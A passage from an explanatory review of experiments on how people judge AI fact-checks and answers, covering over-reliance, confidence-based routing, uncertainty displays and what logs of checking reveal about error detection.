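| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 86% | 45% | 74% |

Agreement was highest when people saw the reasoning and verdicts, while accuracy and error detection were best when they saw only the search results and quotations. d′, a signal detection measure of how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 0.9 for unaided people, 1.2 with search results and quotations, and 1.0 with everything in the last row. Adding the reasoning and verdicts mainly made people more willing to accept the AI's conclusions.

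Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as people with an aid doing worse than unaided people on sentences the AI got wrong. They found clear over-reliance when people saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts, with or without the AI's confidence, and also when people saw only the overall verdict and the confidence score. A low confidence score therefore didn't stop people from following a bad verdict.

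Another group saw two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts, in effect a one-turn debate. They did not over-rely on the AI, but their accuracy was 64.9%, no better than without help. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and the two fact-checks together were twice as long as the next longest aid, so people may have ignored much of the text.

The evidence that verdicts can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. Search results and quotations improved overall accuracy with a p-value of 0.023, which is weak evidence when nine aids were each compared with no help. Overall accuracy was also not significantly higher with search results and quotations than with everything listed in the last row of the table. When Jain and colleagues offered other groups a bonus for accuracy, verdicts and reasoning again led to over-reliance, but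 quotations no longer gave a significant overall benefit.

The best aid also depends on how often the AI is right. If people kept the same acceptance rates, also showing them the reasoning and verdicts would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set of sentences, so an experiment on all of them might have favoured this display even though it causes over-reliance.

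People also rated their confidence in each judgment, but Jain and colleagues did not analyse those ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the displays that led people to accept more errors also made them more confident.

### Using the AI's confidence to decide what people check

Jain and colleagues chose the 280 sentences so that people would check only the cases where the AI was unsure. In an earlier experiment, 475 unaided people had rated all 1,918 sentences. Their majority rating was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

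Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

The table shows overall accuracy when different people handled the low-confidence sentences:

| Who rated the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
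| The AI | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first experiment | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, later experiment | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, final experiment | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, final experiment | 90.5% |

Practice may explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% that Jain and colleagues highlight as the benefit of adding the quotations. Many of the people in the later experiment had already practised the task. By the final experiment, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. That final experiment ran both conditions at the same time, and the difference between them was only 0.2 points.

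An aid can also start to reduce people's accuracy as they get better at the task. In the final experiment, showing people the full output, including verdicts and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A trial with newcomers may therefore not predict how an aid will affect people who do the job every day.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the approach would work more widely. They used questions on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception, with over 420 human participants and GPT-5-mini as the AI. They chose thresholds using 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952.

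The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing the right one when they differed could not have raised accuracy above about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

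Xu and colleagues also tried two aids on questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

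Xu and colleagues take this difference as evidence of over-reliance. But people did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they had without help, so there was no over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition. Many questions also had more than two possible answers, so people could be wrong without having accepted the AI's answer. A count of how often people gave the AI's own wrong answer, with and without help, would be stronger evidence.

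For the other aid, the AI broke each question into parts, people answered the parts it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. This seemed to help with some factual and reading questions, but accuracy was 0% on all three deception tasks. When people had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, the assisting AI split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked about deception. The test included only 17 deception questions, so the 0% is a very rough estimate, but the procedure was clearly flawed because people could answer every part correctly without addressing the question they were meant to judge.

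### Displays of uncertainty

Designers can show people the AI's confidence and let them decide which cases to check, instead of using it to choose the cases for them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, four right and four wrong, with links to sources and a built-in search panel. The researchers logged how people used the links and the panel.

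One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a single percentage for the whole answer, a diagram giving a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded darker where the AI was less sure. The error-detection rates in the table can be calculated from the agreement and accuracy figures because the AI was right exactly half the time.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
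|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| AI errors detected | 48% | 46% | 48% | 42% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

Word shading raised agreement but not accuracy, because people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The percentages for the whole answer and for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers, again with no clear change in accuracy. Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only that would have missed both effects.

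Checking changed most in the group that saw a percentage for each step. Participants in this group clicked a link on about 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They were also more likely to report relying on the AI. Yet agreement, accuracy and error detection were almost the same in the two groups.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside sources. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the AI's claim, so this extra content may have mattered as much as the percentages. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy of several percentage points, so it doesn't show that reducing outside checks was harmless.

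### What records of checking can and cannot show

The agreement rate counts a judge who accepts an AI's answer after reading two sources the same as one who accepts it at a glance. Researchers can tell them apart by logging links opened, searches made, tests run on a program or time spent. This logging doesn't require an answer key, so an organisation can also do it during ordinary work.

But these records of what a judge did don't show that it helped. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people recorded their screens while doing about 20 minutes of research on each question, and were still no more accurate than the AI. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only search results spent the longest on each sentence but were 68.7% accurate, compared with 67.3% for unaided people. One participant in the medical experiment reported searching the web carefully and being very confident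 in the answers, but got half of them wrong.

A judge with no recorded checks hasn't necessarily deferred to the AI either. The judge may already know the answer, notice a contradiction in the AI's reasoning or look something up on another device. People who saw the step-by-step diagram could study its arguments without opening a link or searching.

With an answer key, researchers can connect checking to error detection. Let v be the share of the AI's wrong answers that judges check, s the share of those checked errors that they reject, and u the share of unchecked errors that they reject. Then

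Error-detection rate = v × s + (1 − v) × u

Suppose that judges check 40% of wrong answers, and that they reject 70% of the ones they check and 30% of the ones they don't. They detect 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46% of errors. A new interface doubles checking to 80%, but the checks are hastier and judges reject only 50% of the wrong answers they check. They still detect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46% of errors, although a dashboard that counted checks would show a large improvement.

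Researchers should also report how often judges check right answers. If judges check wrong answers more often than right ones, that suggests they notice signs of error. Checking both equally often may waste much of their time if the AI is usually right.

Judges choose what to check, so the gap between s and u doesn't measure the effect of checking. If they mostly check answers they already suspect, they might have rejected many of those answers without checking. Checking can also look harmful even when it helps, if judges mostly check difficult questions. Researchers can measure the effect by making sources available on a random half of the questions and comparing error detection with and without them.
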